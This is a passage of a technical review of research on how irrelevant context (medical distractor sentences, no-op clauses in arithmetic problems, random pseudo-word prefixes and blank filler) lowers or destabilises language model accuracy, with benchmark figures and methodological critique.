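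More elaborate instructions can reduce accuracy. On MedDistractQA, models that first judged whether each sentence was relevant, then reasoned with those judgements in the prompt, scored 3 to 7 points lower than they did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In the small-talk study, Safrai and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to write down the relevant facts before answering. Its score rose from 44.3% to 50.0% on the open questions but fell from 68.9% to 62.3% on the multiple-choice ones.

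A model can be told to rewrite the case without the irrelevant parts and then answer from the rewrite. This works if the rewrite drops the distractor. Llama 3.1 8B kept the distractor in 16% of its rewrites when it was a non-literal term and 37% when it was a bystander remark, and its score on MEDQA-TD rose by 15 points. Qwen3-8B kept the distractor in about nine out of ten rewrites, and its score rose by less than 3 points.

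### Finding and blocking the distracting sentence

EXCISE, the method that gives Hong and colleagues' paper its title, does not rely on the model's stated opinion of what is relevant. It works on attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. The software blocks attention to each sentence of the case in turn and recalculates the logits of the answer letters. A sentence's score is the amount by which blocking it reduces the lead of the model's current choice over the runner-up:

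score = (lead with the sentence) − (lead with the sentence blocked).

Suppose the wrong answer, teardrop cells, leads the right answer by 0.6 when the parrot is in the case and trails it by 0.9 when the parrot is blocked. The parrot's score is then 0.6 − (−0.9) = 1.5.

In an unaltered question, the highest-scoring sentence often describes a vital symptom, and always blocking it lowered accuracy on these questions by 8 to 10 points. EXCISE therefore also compares the model's internal representations of that sentence and the rest of the case, and blocks the sentence only if it fits much worse than the others. This check works because the distractor was the worst-fitting sentence in 78–93% of the questions where it had made a right answer wrong. The models' internal states thus contained information that the distractor was out of place, even though it changed their answers.

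On MEDQA-TD, EXCISE raised scores from 33.7% to 56.4% for Qwen3-8B, from 40.7% to 57.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 37.7% to 59.2% for Meerkat. The gains on MedDistractQA were smaller, at 5 to 11 points. The models also lost about 2 points on questions without a distractor, because EXCISE sometimes blocked a sentence that mattered.

Hong and colleagues also tried permanently switching off the parts of the network that earlier research had linked to distraction. This raised average accuracy on MEDQA-TD from 41% to 59% in four models, but when the added sentence pointed to the right answer, accuracy fell from 79% to 33%. The models had learned to avoid whatever answer the sentence suggested instead of ignoring the sentence.

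EXCISE is still a research method. It needs a list of possible answers and access to the model's internal workings, so a hospital could not use it for an open-ended consultation or with a proprietary chatbot. It also takes about 18 to 20 times as long as a single direct answer.

### Newer models and more persuasive context

Stronger models should have fewer borderline answers that a distractor could change. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 answered 92% of MedQA questions correctly with the usual four options. It also reports that "distractors" lower GPT-5.2's score, but there the word means additional wrong options, which make any multiple-choice question harder.

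*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested newer models by adding as many as five irrelevant old reports to chest X-ray cases. The reports were about other parts of the body or unrelated findings. GPT-5's score fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85, and fewer than 3% of their correct answers became wrong. General open models were much more sensitive. This is good evidence that the two proprietary models can handle irrelevant medical context, but it is weaker evidence about the kind of sentence in MedDistractQA, because the reports were not written to suggest a particular wrong answer.

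A patient who argues for a wrong answer misleads a chatbot more than one who mentions it in a joke. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had a simulated patient stick to a wrong MedQA option through three rounds of conversation, emphasizing the symptoms that fitted it. Accuracy fell by about 7 to 39 points in six older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and changes to the prompt helped little. A patient's account is relevant to a diagnosis, so the model can't simply ignore it. Much of the lost accuracy returned when a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, made the diagnosis from the finished conversation.

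## Irrelevant numbers in arithmetic problems

Most of the sentences added to the medical questions named a wrong answer from the list of options. School arithmetic problems usually have no options, so an irrelevant sentence causes errors by adding another number or disrupting the model's working. Researchers have tested this since 2023, and some have used the results to argue that language models can't reason. Much of the dispute over that claim is about whether the added numbers really were irrelevant.

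### One added sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) made many versions of each of 100 problems from GSM8K, adding a single sentence each time. They called the resulting dataset GSM-IC, for "irrelevant context". In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that require 5, 4 and 4 tickets. One version adds how far her neighbor rides to the bus station every day, and another gives somebody's shoe size. Jeanne still needs 8 more tickets, and Shi and colleagues checked by hand that none of the added sentences changed an answer.

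The tests used two OpenAI models of the time, Codex and GPT-3.5. When Codex worked step by step, its accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% on a sample of 4,000 altered ones. Accuracy fell the most, to 63.1%, when the added sentence was on the problem's topic, compared with 80.7% when it was on another topic. Accuracy was 68.3% when the added sentence mentioned a relative or neighbor of someone in the problem, and 76.6% when it mentioned a stranger. The size of the added number mattered less.

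Models sometimes gave wrong answers without using the added number. In another problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence was about her neighbor, who buys shampoo every 10 months. With one style of prompt, Codex attributed the 10 months to Maria and answered $960. With another, it ignored the 10 but also ignored that each bar lasts two months, and answered $96.

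The starting score of 95% is inflated because Shi and colleagues kept only problems solved with at least one of their prompting methods. With the same step-by-step prompt, Codex solved about 60% of ordinary GSM8K problems. It therefore probably solved some of the 100 selected problems by luck or by a narrow margin, and almost any change of wording could have made it fail on those. The experiment included no harmless rewordings for comparison.

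Codex got every version right for only 6 of the 100 problems. This makes it look less accurate than it was, because the sample had about 40 versions of each problem. A model that got each version right 98% of the time, independently, would get all 40 right for only about 45% of the problems.

Codex could usually find the right answer if it had several attempts. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 answers to each altered problem and took the most common one, accuracy rose to 88.1%, and at least one of the 20 was right for 99.7% of the problems. Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised its single-answer accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the drop from 95%.

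### Clauses that look relevant

The better-known experiment is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. A further test, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that looked relevant but was meant to have no effect on the answer ("no-op" is a programming term for an instruction that does nothing).

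In the main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table gives the percentage of right answers for eight of the 25 models.

| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Loss (points) |
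|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Phi-3 medium | 82.5 | 29.4 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate solution steps from their training data and do not reason logically. They noticed, for example, that models often turned mentions of a discount into multiplication, whatever the context.

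Their other main claim, that scores fall when only the names and numbers change, has held up less well. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors found a significant fall in only 3 of the 25 models (*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, ICLR Blogposts). Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran 20 of the models and found a significant change in 8 (*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, 2026). They also showed that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, and that this accounted for 4 of those 8 changes.

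The loss from the added clauses is far too large to be chance, and Ivanova and her co-authors found it significant for every model. Larger numbers cannot explain the loss either, because both columns of the table use problems from the same templates. It is unclear what the models were doing when they used the clause.

### Problems built from graphs

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate GSM-DC, a set of problems containing sentences that are certain to be irrelevant. The program first draws a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow means that one quantity helps to determine another. The arrows never form a loop, so the program can pick one quantity as the question and trace every quantity needed to calculate it.

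The program then turns a chosen number of leftover quantities into distractors. Arrows can run from the solution to a distractor, making the distractor depend on the answer, but never from a distractor to the solution. Finally, the program uses a template to turn each quantity into a sentence and shuffles the distractors among the rest.

In one GSM-DC problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many Meat Markets there are. The answer is 16 (3 + 1 = 4, then 4 × 4 = 16), but GSM-DC records it as 1 because it keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so that large numbers don't cause mistakes. The distractors include the statement that the Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets and a definition of the number of Seafood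 Supermarkets as the sum of three quantities from the problem.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with 2 to 5 steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. Accuracy fell as the number of distractors increased. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's share of fully correct solutions fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%.

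These scores are low even with one distractor because the marking is strict. A solution passes only if every equation is correct and uses only quantities already defined in the solution. Final answers were correct more often, so these scores overstate how often a user would have received a wrong answer.

Longer problems also seem to suffer more from distractors. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate E as roughly proportional to a power of the number of distractors m:

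E ∝ m^δ.

The reported δ for Grok-3-Beta is about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step ones. Doubling the distractors would therefore multiply errors by 2^0.11 ≈ 1.08 on two-step problems and 2^0.49 ≈ 1.40 on five-step ones. But the larger exponent doesn't fit the scores above, because it implies almost four times as many errors with fifteen distractors as with one, whereas Grok's errors on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%. Perhaps the exponent comes from a different measure. I would trust the direction of this result more than the formula.

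### Training with distractors

To test whether models can learn to ignore distractors, Yang and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems each. The copies differed in how many distractors their training problems contained. The table gives the percentage of fully correct solutions on new problems. The first two result columns cover problems of up to 15 steps, the longest in training, and the last covers problems of 16 to 22 steps.

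| Distractors in training | Test without distractors | Test with distractors | Longer problems with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 13.2 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 6.9 |
| Moderate number | 69.4 | 65.8 | 7.2 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 18.6 |
| Mixture | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.3 |

The copy trained only on clean problems lost 46 points when distractors appeared, while the copy trained with many distractors lost about 4 and did just as well on clean problems. It is unclear why training with few distractors lowered scores on clean problems. No kind of training helped much with problems longer than those in training, but using a second model to score partial solutions raised the best result on these longer problems from 18.6% to 24.2%.

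The clean-trained copy failed mostly by choosing the wrong steps, since it followed the right path in only 41% of the problems with distractors. Practice on tidy exam questions may teach a model to treat every sentence as a clue, and this result is better evidence for that than the medical studies are. However, it comes from one very small model, and larger models will also have been trained on plenty of untidy text.

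### The 2026 re-run

In March 2026, Benjamin Sturgeon repeated the NoOp experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had never released GSM-NoOp, so he had to use new clauses. He later published the audited questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, using the published NoOp examples as a guide, and 945 of the clauses were usable. GPT-5.5, from a rival company, then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. Sturgeon kept only the 117 (12.4%) labelled truly irrelevant. Opus had been told to avoid ambiguity, so it is evidently hard to write a clause that looks relevant but isn't.

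On all 945 questions, scores fell by about as much as in the 2024 experiment. On the 117 audited questions, they fell by 0 to 2 points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero for all three models. Nearly all of the drop in the re-run therefore came from clauses the auditor had rejected.

### The argument that models read the clause fairly

Sturgeon concludes that the models were making a reasonable guess about what the questioner meant. The argument runs as follows:

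1. People normally mention things because they matter. The philosopher Paul Grice called this the maxim of relation ("be relevant") and held that listeners rely on it to work out what a speaker means.
2. Someone solving an arithmetic problem may therefore assume that each number is there for a purpose.
3. Many of the supposedly irrelevant clauses could change the sum on a natural reading.
4. A solver who uses such a clause has answered a fair reading of the question, so marking the answer wrong does not show a failure of reasoning.

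One clause that GPT-5.5 kept offers 15% off "for purchases of 50 or more anchors", but the customer is buying fewer. To use invented numbers, suppose the customer wants 20 anchors at $10 each. The discount does not apply, so the bill is $200. A model that answers $170 has made a mistake, because no sensible reading gives that total.

In one excluded clause, officials later review three of Qasim's baskets and confirm them as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers. If the problem gives him ten 3-pointers and the question is how many points he scored, the answer key is 10 × 3 = 30, which leaves out the review. A solver who applies the review gets 7 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 27, which is arguably the better answer. As with "The Wedding March", the marking would count a valid second reading as an error.

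The second premise is stronger for exam problems than for ordinary conversation. In both the original experiment and the re-run, each question came after eight solved GSM8K problems in which every number is needed. Those examples were good evidence that every number in the next question would be needed too.

The third premise fits some of Apple's published examples better than others. One question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Donating bread doesn't change its price, but the word "if" makes the donation part of the question, and a reader could easily think it should be taken into account. Another question is how much Liam should pay "now" for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The word "now" makes last year's prices irrelevant, so o1-preview was wrong to take off 10%.

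The kiwi problem is somewhere in between. Grice's maxim explains why a reader would look for a reason that the five small kiwis are mentioned, but the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and the small ones still count. Subtracting them makes sense only if the reader supposes that he threw them away.

The scoring also penalises careful answers, because Sturgeon followed the original method of treating the last number in a response as the answer. A model that replied "190, or 185 if you leave out the small ones" would be marked wrong, though many users would prefer that reply to either number alone.

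### How much the audit can show

The audited set is small. If a model gets about 95% of 117 questions right, the margin of error on its score is

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 117) ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 points either way. A loss of 2 points amounts to two or three questions. Some of the questions also share a template and differ only in their names and numbers, which makes the true margin wider. The re-run therefore rules out a loss of 30 points on these clauses, but not one of 3 or 4. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 1,800 questions.

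Audits also differ on what counts as irrelevant. Sturgeon had Opus 4.6 audit the clauses too, and it accepted 36%, three times as many as GPT-5.5. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

This may be less damaging than it looks. If the figure refers to the decision to keep or drop a clause, it implies that Opus also accepted about 100 of the 117 clauses that GPT-5.5 accepted, so the auditors would have differed mainly in how strict they were. The losses were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus accepted, where the same calculation gives a margin of about 2 points. But Opus is a poor judge of the clauses because it wrote them and was one of the models tested.

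A harder problem is that the audit may have kept the easiest distractors. GPT-5.5, itself a language model, may have flagged as possibly relevant the same clauses that lead other models into mistakes. Removing those clauses would make scores recover even if the errors were plain mistakes. The audit did keep the bulk discount, which is some evidence against this because Mirzadeh and colleagues saw models misuse that kind of clause. But it also kept a clause saying that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, which would mislead hardly anyone.

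Giving people the excluded questions could settle the point, but neither Mirzadeh and colleagues nor Sturgeon tested people. If people subtracted, discounted and corrected about as often as the models did, the fair-reading argument would be very strong. If they mostly ignored the clauses, the models' answers would look more like errors. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of children and some adults, so people would probably make some mistakes too.

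No one can run the audit on the original questions while Apple keeps them private. Mirzadeh and colleagues say they checked samples from their templates by hand, but do not say whether they looked for added clauses that could fairly change the answer. Opus's unaudited clauses produced similar losses, which suggests that the two sets were alike, though different clauses can produce the same average loss.

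### Losses that a fair reading does not explain

The argument is much weaker for the older models. No reasonable person would use a stranger's shoe size to work out how many tickets Jeanne needs, yet adding off-topic sentences of this kind lowered Codex's score from 95.0% to 80.7%. How Shi and colleagues selected their problems may explain part of the drop, but probably not all 14 points.

If models used the clauses only because they assumed that every number mattered, showing them solved problems with irrelevant numbers should help. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by replacing the eight solved problems with eight from GSM-NoOp whose solutions ignored the added clause. Llama 3 8B scored the same as before and Phi-3 slightly lower. A cooperative reader would have learned from the examples to ignore such clauses, so the fair-reading argument looks wrong for these small models. In Shi and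 colleagues' experiment, a solved example with a distractor raised Codex's score, but only from 72.4% to 76.8%. Ivanova and her co-authors suggest telling models that some of the information may be irrelevant. Trying that on the 828 clauses that GPT-5.5 rejected would be an easy way to test the argument for current models.

More recent experiments still find lower accuracy in small models. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, surrounded each problem with other complete problems, repeated the target question at the end and told the model to answer only that one. The other numbers therefore could not reasonably be read as part of the target problem. Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters performed well with a moderate number of extra maths problems, but did worse when the extra problems shared the target's topic and needed a different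 operation.

Mixing the problems together did far more harm. The average score in maths was 89.5% with every sentence in order, 76.3% with the sentences shuffled within each problem and 55.1% with the sentences of different problems interleaved. Shuffling within a problem lowered the score without adding any new numbers, so much of the loss comes from the disorder.

*DAGGER* (2026) reports that distractors about closely related people or things still cause the most errors in Bengali maths problems, with error rates of 46–94%. Models built for reasoning did better than ordinary ones but lost 14 to 20 points. Most models do worse in Bengali than in English, and without an audit of the added sentences, we can't tell how many of these losses would remain after one. Irrelevant numbers can affect reasoning models in English too. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small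 reasoning model, gave much more attention to the distractors in simple arithmetic problems when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

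## Random letters placed before a question

Zhang and colleagues placed thousands of pseudo-words, such as "nwz grfogdm qzdk", before ordinary test questions to see how much a model's answers change when the added text has no content. These strings leave nothing to interpret, whereas people can argue about whether five small kiwis belong in the total.

### The nonsense and the questions

The researchers generated 10,000 strings of three to eight random letters, excluding any that were English words. They used these strings to make ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. They sent each text to the model as a separate message, just before the question.

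The questions came from four tests: 500 from the exam-style MMLU-Pro, 190 from GPQA Diamond, 500 from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts) and 500 from SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Eight models answered each question 20 times without nonsense and 20 times with it, twice for each nonsense text. The prompt asked for an answer and a brief explanation, and all models ran at temperature 1. GPT-5.4 mini marked the 67,600 answers from each model. Six of the models ran with reasoning switched off. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, have no option to turn it off, so they ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

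### Instability and worst-tail degradation

For each question, the change d is the share of right answers with nonsense minus the share without it. An ordinary benchmark reports only the average of these changes, in which gains and losses cancel. Zhang and colleagues therefore added two measures. Instability is the average size of the change, ignoring its sign:

instability = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |d_N|) / N.

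Worst-tail degradation is the average fall among the tenth of the questions that fell the most.

Suppose a test has ten questions, and adding random letters raises the share of right answers by 0.5 on one question, lowers it by 0.5 on another and doesn't change it on the other eight. The average change is 0, the instability is (0.5 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.10, and the worst-tail degradation is 0.5, because the worst tenth of the test is the one question where the share fell.

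Both measures would be above zero even if nonsense had no effect, because scores vary by chance and the worst tenth includes the unluckiest questions. Zhang and colleagues estimated this "noise floor" with a bootstrap, a method that reuses the data to imitate repeated experiments. For each question, they drew answers at random from the 20 given without nonsense and labelled some of them as if they had been given with nonsense, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. They averaged the results over 1,000 rounds to get the floor, then subtracted it from the measured values.

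Subtracting noise lowered GPT-5.4's instability on MMLU-Pro from 6.7 points to 4.6. For GPT-5.5, about half of the raw instability and half of the raw worst-tail figure were noise.

The correction for luck probably subtracts slightly too much. When random letters really do change the odds of a correct answer, luck shrinks the measured change about as often as it enlarges it, so there is less to subtract. As a check, Zhang and colleagues used half of the answers to choose the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure that tenth's fall. The fall was larger than with the main method in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and test.

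### Steady averages, unsteady questions

The table gives the results for two of the tests in percentage points, after the noise correction for instability and the worst tenth.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: average change | MMLU-Pro: instability | MMLU-Pro: fall in worst tenth | GPQA: average change | GPQA: instability | GPQA: fall in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
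| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

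GPT-5.5's average score changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four tests. GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro did not change, but its accuracy on the worst-hit tenth of the questions fell by about 20 points. Accuracy on most questions hardly changed, and the tenth that gained most and the tenth that lost most accounted for 88% of the total change.

The OpenAI models and Grok are better examples of hidden instability, where large gains and losses cancel out, than Gemini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Gemini's instability of 13.6 points on GPQA is the highest in the study, but its average also rose by 8.5 points, which an ordinary benchmark would have shown. Before the noise correction, it gained about 12 points and lost about 4. Mistral Large 3 had the largest worst-tail fall and lost more than it gained. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average fell by 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

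### How the answers went wrong

One MMLU-Pro question is "Compute 22 / 2 + 9", with ten options. In both published replies, GPT-5.4 first chose 19, which is wrong. It then reached 20 in its explanation and changed its choice when the question appeared alone, but when random letters came first, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept 19.

Adding random letters also corrected some answers. In one example, GPT-5.4 was asked which of ten "vowels" has no vertical axis of symmetry. It normally chose Z, which is not a vowel, but when random letters came before the question, it correctly chose E.

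GPT-5.5 classified the errors in pairs of right and wrong replies to questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy had changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, calculation mistakes made up 62% of the errors that the random letters introduced and 37% of those they removed. On SimpleQA, nearly all the errors, whether introduced or removed, were factual.

Unlike GPT-4o with the joke about single-stranded DNA, the model didn't mention the nonsense or treat it as evidence in any of the published examples. It also can't simply be copying words from its context, because the pseudo-words don't appear in the answers.

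### Repeatable but not predictable

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the random letters consistently affected the same questions by randomly splitting each model's answers in half and comparing the changes in the two halves. The correlation averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro and between 0.50 and 0.62 on the other tests, so the changes are largely a stable property of the model and the question. However, both halves used the same ten texts, and the correlation would probably be a little lower with new ones.

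This repeatability makes the lack of any correlation between models on MMLU-Pro more striking. Sampling noise would have lowered a true correlation of 0.30 to no less than 0.22. Two models' lists of the 50 worst-affected questions typically shared about eight questions, compared with the five expected by chance.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with the pseudo-words replaced by random real tokens, random web pages, or an earlier conversation of 20 unrelated test questions. The earlier conversation caused the most instability on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, perhaps because it looked most like the task. The effects of the different kinds of irrelevant text were only partly correlated, with a lower average correlation on SimpleQA (0.24) than on MMLU-Pro (0.37).

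If all these comparisons used the same 20 answers without added text, chance variation in those answers would have raised the correlations. The increase is probably small, because it would also have raised the correlation between the effects of ten and 10,000 tokens of nonsense, which was only 0.08 for GPT-5.4.

The effect of nonsense is therefore systematic in only one of the introduction's three senses, because it is repeatable within one model. The average rises in some models and tests and falls in others, so finding out whether random letters will spoil a particular model's answer to a particular question requires running the model on that question many times.

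The study did not compare the random letters with a harmless change to the prompt. Meincke and colleagues moved GPT-4o's accuracy on individual GPQA questions by up to 60 points just by turning a request into an order. Random letters may therefore do no more harm than a new greeting or a reworded instruction. A separate run with one bland sentence before each question would have shown whether they do.

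### Ambiguous questions and uncertain models

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash flag every question that was ambiguous or lacked a needed detail. The number of flags a question received had practically no correlation with the size or direction of GPT-5.4's changes. Of the 1,690 questions, 58% received no flags and 5% were flagged by all three models.

This counts against the idea, but how strongly depends on how accurate the flags are. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, GPT-4.1 flagged half of the clear questions as ambiguous. The instructions here were stricter and included examples, but no one checked the flags against human judgement. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary annotators could not judge such specialised questions.

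The model's uncertainty was a better guide to the size of the change. It was measured as p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers without nonsense, so it is largest when the model is right half the time. Its correlation with the size of the change, on a log-odds scale, was 0.66 at first, but both quantities had been calculated from the same answers. With separate answers for each, the correlation fell to 0.21. Noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to a correlation of about 0.43, so the link is modest but real. Uncertainty barely predicted whether an answer would get better or worse.

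*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) suggests why close decisions are the ones that change. It tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model that handles pictures, on yes-or-no questions about what a picture contains. Random Wikipedia text, presented as possibly related, changed the margin m between the logits of the two answers in a regular way:

new margin ≈ 0.55m − 1.05.

A margin of 1 becomes −0.50, so the answer flips, while a margin of 5 becomes 1.70 and the answer stays the same. The line accounted for about 90% of the variation, and assigning different random texts to the questions gave almost the same line. On this line, only margins between 0 and about 1.9 change sign, always from positive to negative, so the direction of a flip was also predictable for this model. Zhang and colleagues' models showed no one-way pattern, and questions with many possible answers leave more room for irregular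 changes.

### Length, reasoning and training

Ten tokens of nonsense (about three pseudo-words) were enough to cause measurable instability on MMLU-Pro. The worst-tail fall kept growing up to 10,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 but levelled off after 100 for GPT-5.5. The affected questions also changed with the length of the nonsense. The correlation between the changes caused by 10 and 100 tokens was 0.59 for GPT-5.4 and 0.54 for GPT-5.5. Between 10 and 10,000 tokens, it was only 0.08 and 0.24.

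Models were much more stable when they reasoned before answering. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 wrote about 130 tokens of reasoning per question and became nearly as stable as GPT-5.5. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail fall from 19.7 to 6.4 points. On SimpleQA, the same instruction reduced the worst-tail fall only from 11.8 to 7.6 points, presumably because reasoning doesn't help much when the model can't recall a fact.

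Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tail fall in GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made far fewer calculation slips, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) also found that long irrelevant text makes models reason for less time and get more of the harder problems wrong, so reasoning is not a dependable protection.

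Training a model to be a better chatbot can make it less stable. Zhang and colleagues tested open models on MMLU, an older and easier exam-style test, with 1,000 tokens of nonsense placed before each question. The chat version of Gemma 4 12B gave the right answer an average probability of 78.5%, compared with 58.5% for the base version, but its worst-tail fall was also larger, at 40.7 points compared with 24.5. The correlation between the two versions' changes was only 0.01, so further training had changed which questions were fragile. Qwen3.5-9B also became less stable. The developers of Olmo 3 7B publish its intermediate versions, which show that instability grew gradually as the model learned to answer the questions. It then rose substantially when the model was trained on example conversations, though accuracy hardly changed.

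Zhang and colleagues do not explain this. One possible explanation is that chat training concentrates a model's probability on a single answer, as it did with the ambiguous Chinese phrases, so nearly all of the probability moves when the preferred answer changes.

### Blank space and sheer length

Random letters add visible text as well as length. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to add only length. They put filler between the facts of each problem and the question.

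When the filler was essays, Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word from an input of 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Replacing the essays with blank spaces generally made the drops smaller, but accuracy still fell. With 30,000 spaces, Llama and Mistral 7B, the two small models in the study, lost at least 7 points on every task, and Mistral lost 30 points on school arithmetic.

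Larger models coped much better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the arithmetic problems and 1 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 lost 4 points on MMLU but gained 6 in arithmetic. (The published results for Claude contain identical figures for two different tasks, so they are best left aside.)

In their most extreme test, Du and colleagues blocked the small models' attention to the filler. The models could then use only the facts and the question, as in the short version, but the hidden tokens still took up positions between them. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama lost 20 points in arithmetic and 21 on MMLU. Du and colleagues concluded that length alone hurts performance.

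Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the test with a control that changes this interpretation. Five open models with up to 3 billion parameters had to find a four-digit code stated somewhere in a long text. With about 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96–99% of the time. When Liu hid the same filler from the model's attention, accuracy fell to 48–54%. Hiding the text itself lowered accuracy, probably because the model's training included no gaps that long, so this method cannot isolate the effect of length.

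Blank space is also a poor substitute for no filler. On MMLU, the same small model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Although a person would skip over it, a long run of spaces is an unusual input for a language model.

Liu's result doesn't rule out harm from length. Finding a code takes far less work than solving a problem, and Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning. But the large average losses in these experiments come from small models, and the unusual filler causes part of those losses. Zhang and colleagues' 10,000 tokens of random letters lowered GPT-5.5's and GPT-4.1's scores by less than a point on average.

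### Meaningless symbols that help

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* that meaningless text improved answers to maths problems. They inserted a row of repeated slashes between the system prompt and the problem, and all six open models they tested scored higher. Scores rose by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points on the 500 problems of MATH-500 and by 0.2 to 5.2 on AIME 2024, a competition paper. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 5 points is one or two of them.

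Their explanation is that identical symbols all push the model's internal representation of the problem slightly in the same direction, which strengthens weak signals from digits and operators. When they adjusted those signals directly, without adding symbols, they got similar gains. This supports the explanation, although the direct adjustment had its own settings to tune.

The benefit depends on what text is added, how long it is and where it goes. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B normally scored 72.4%. Symbols between the system prompt and the problem raised this to 75.0%, but symbols before the system prompt lowered it to 69.6%, and symbols at a random position lowered it to 51.2%. Symbols at the end of the prompt lowered it to zero because the model kept repeating them. Performance also dropped sharply when the row of symbols was too long, and random sentences lowered performance instead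 of raising it.

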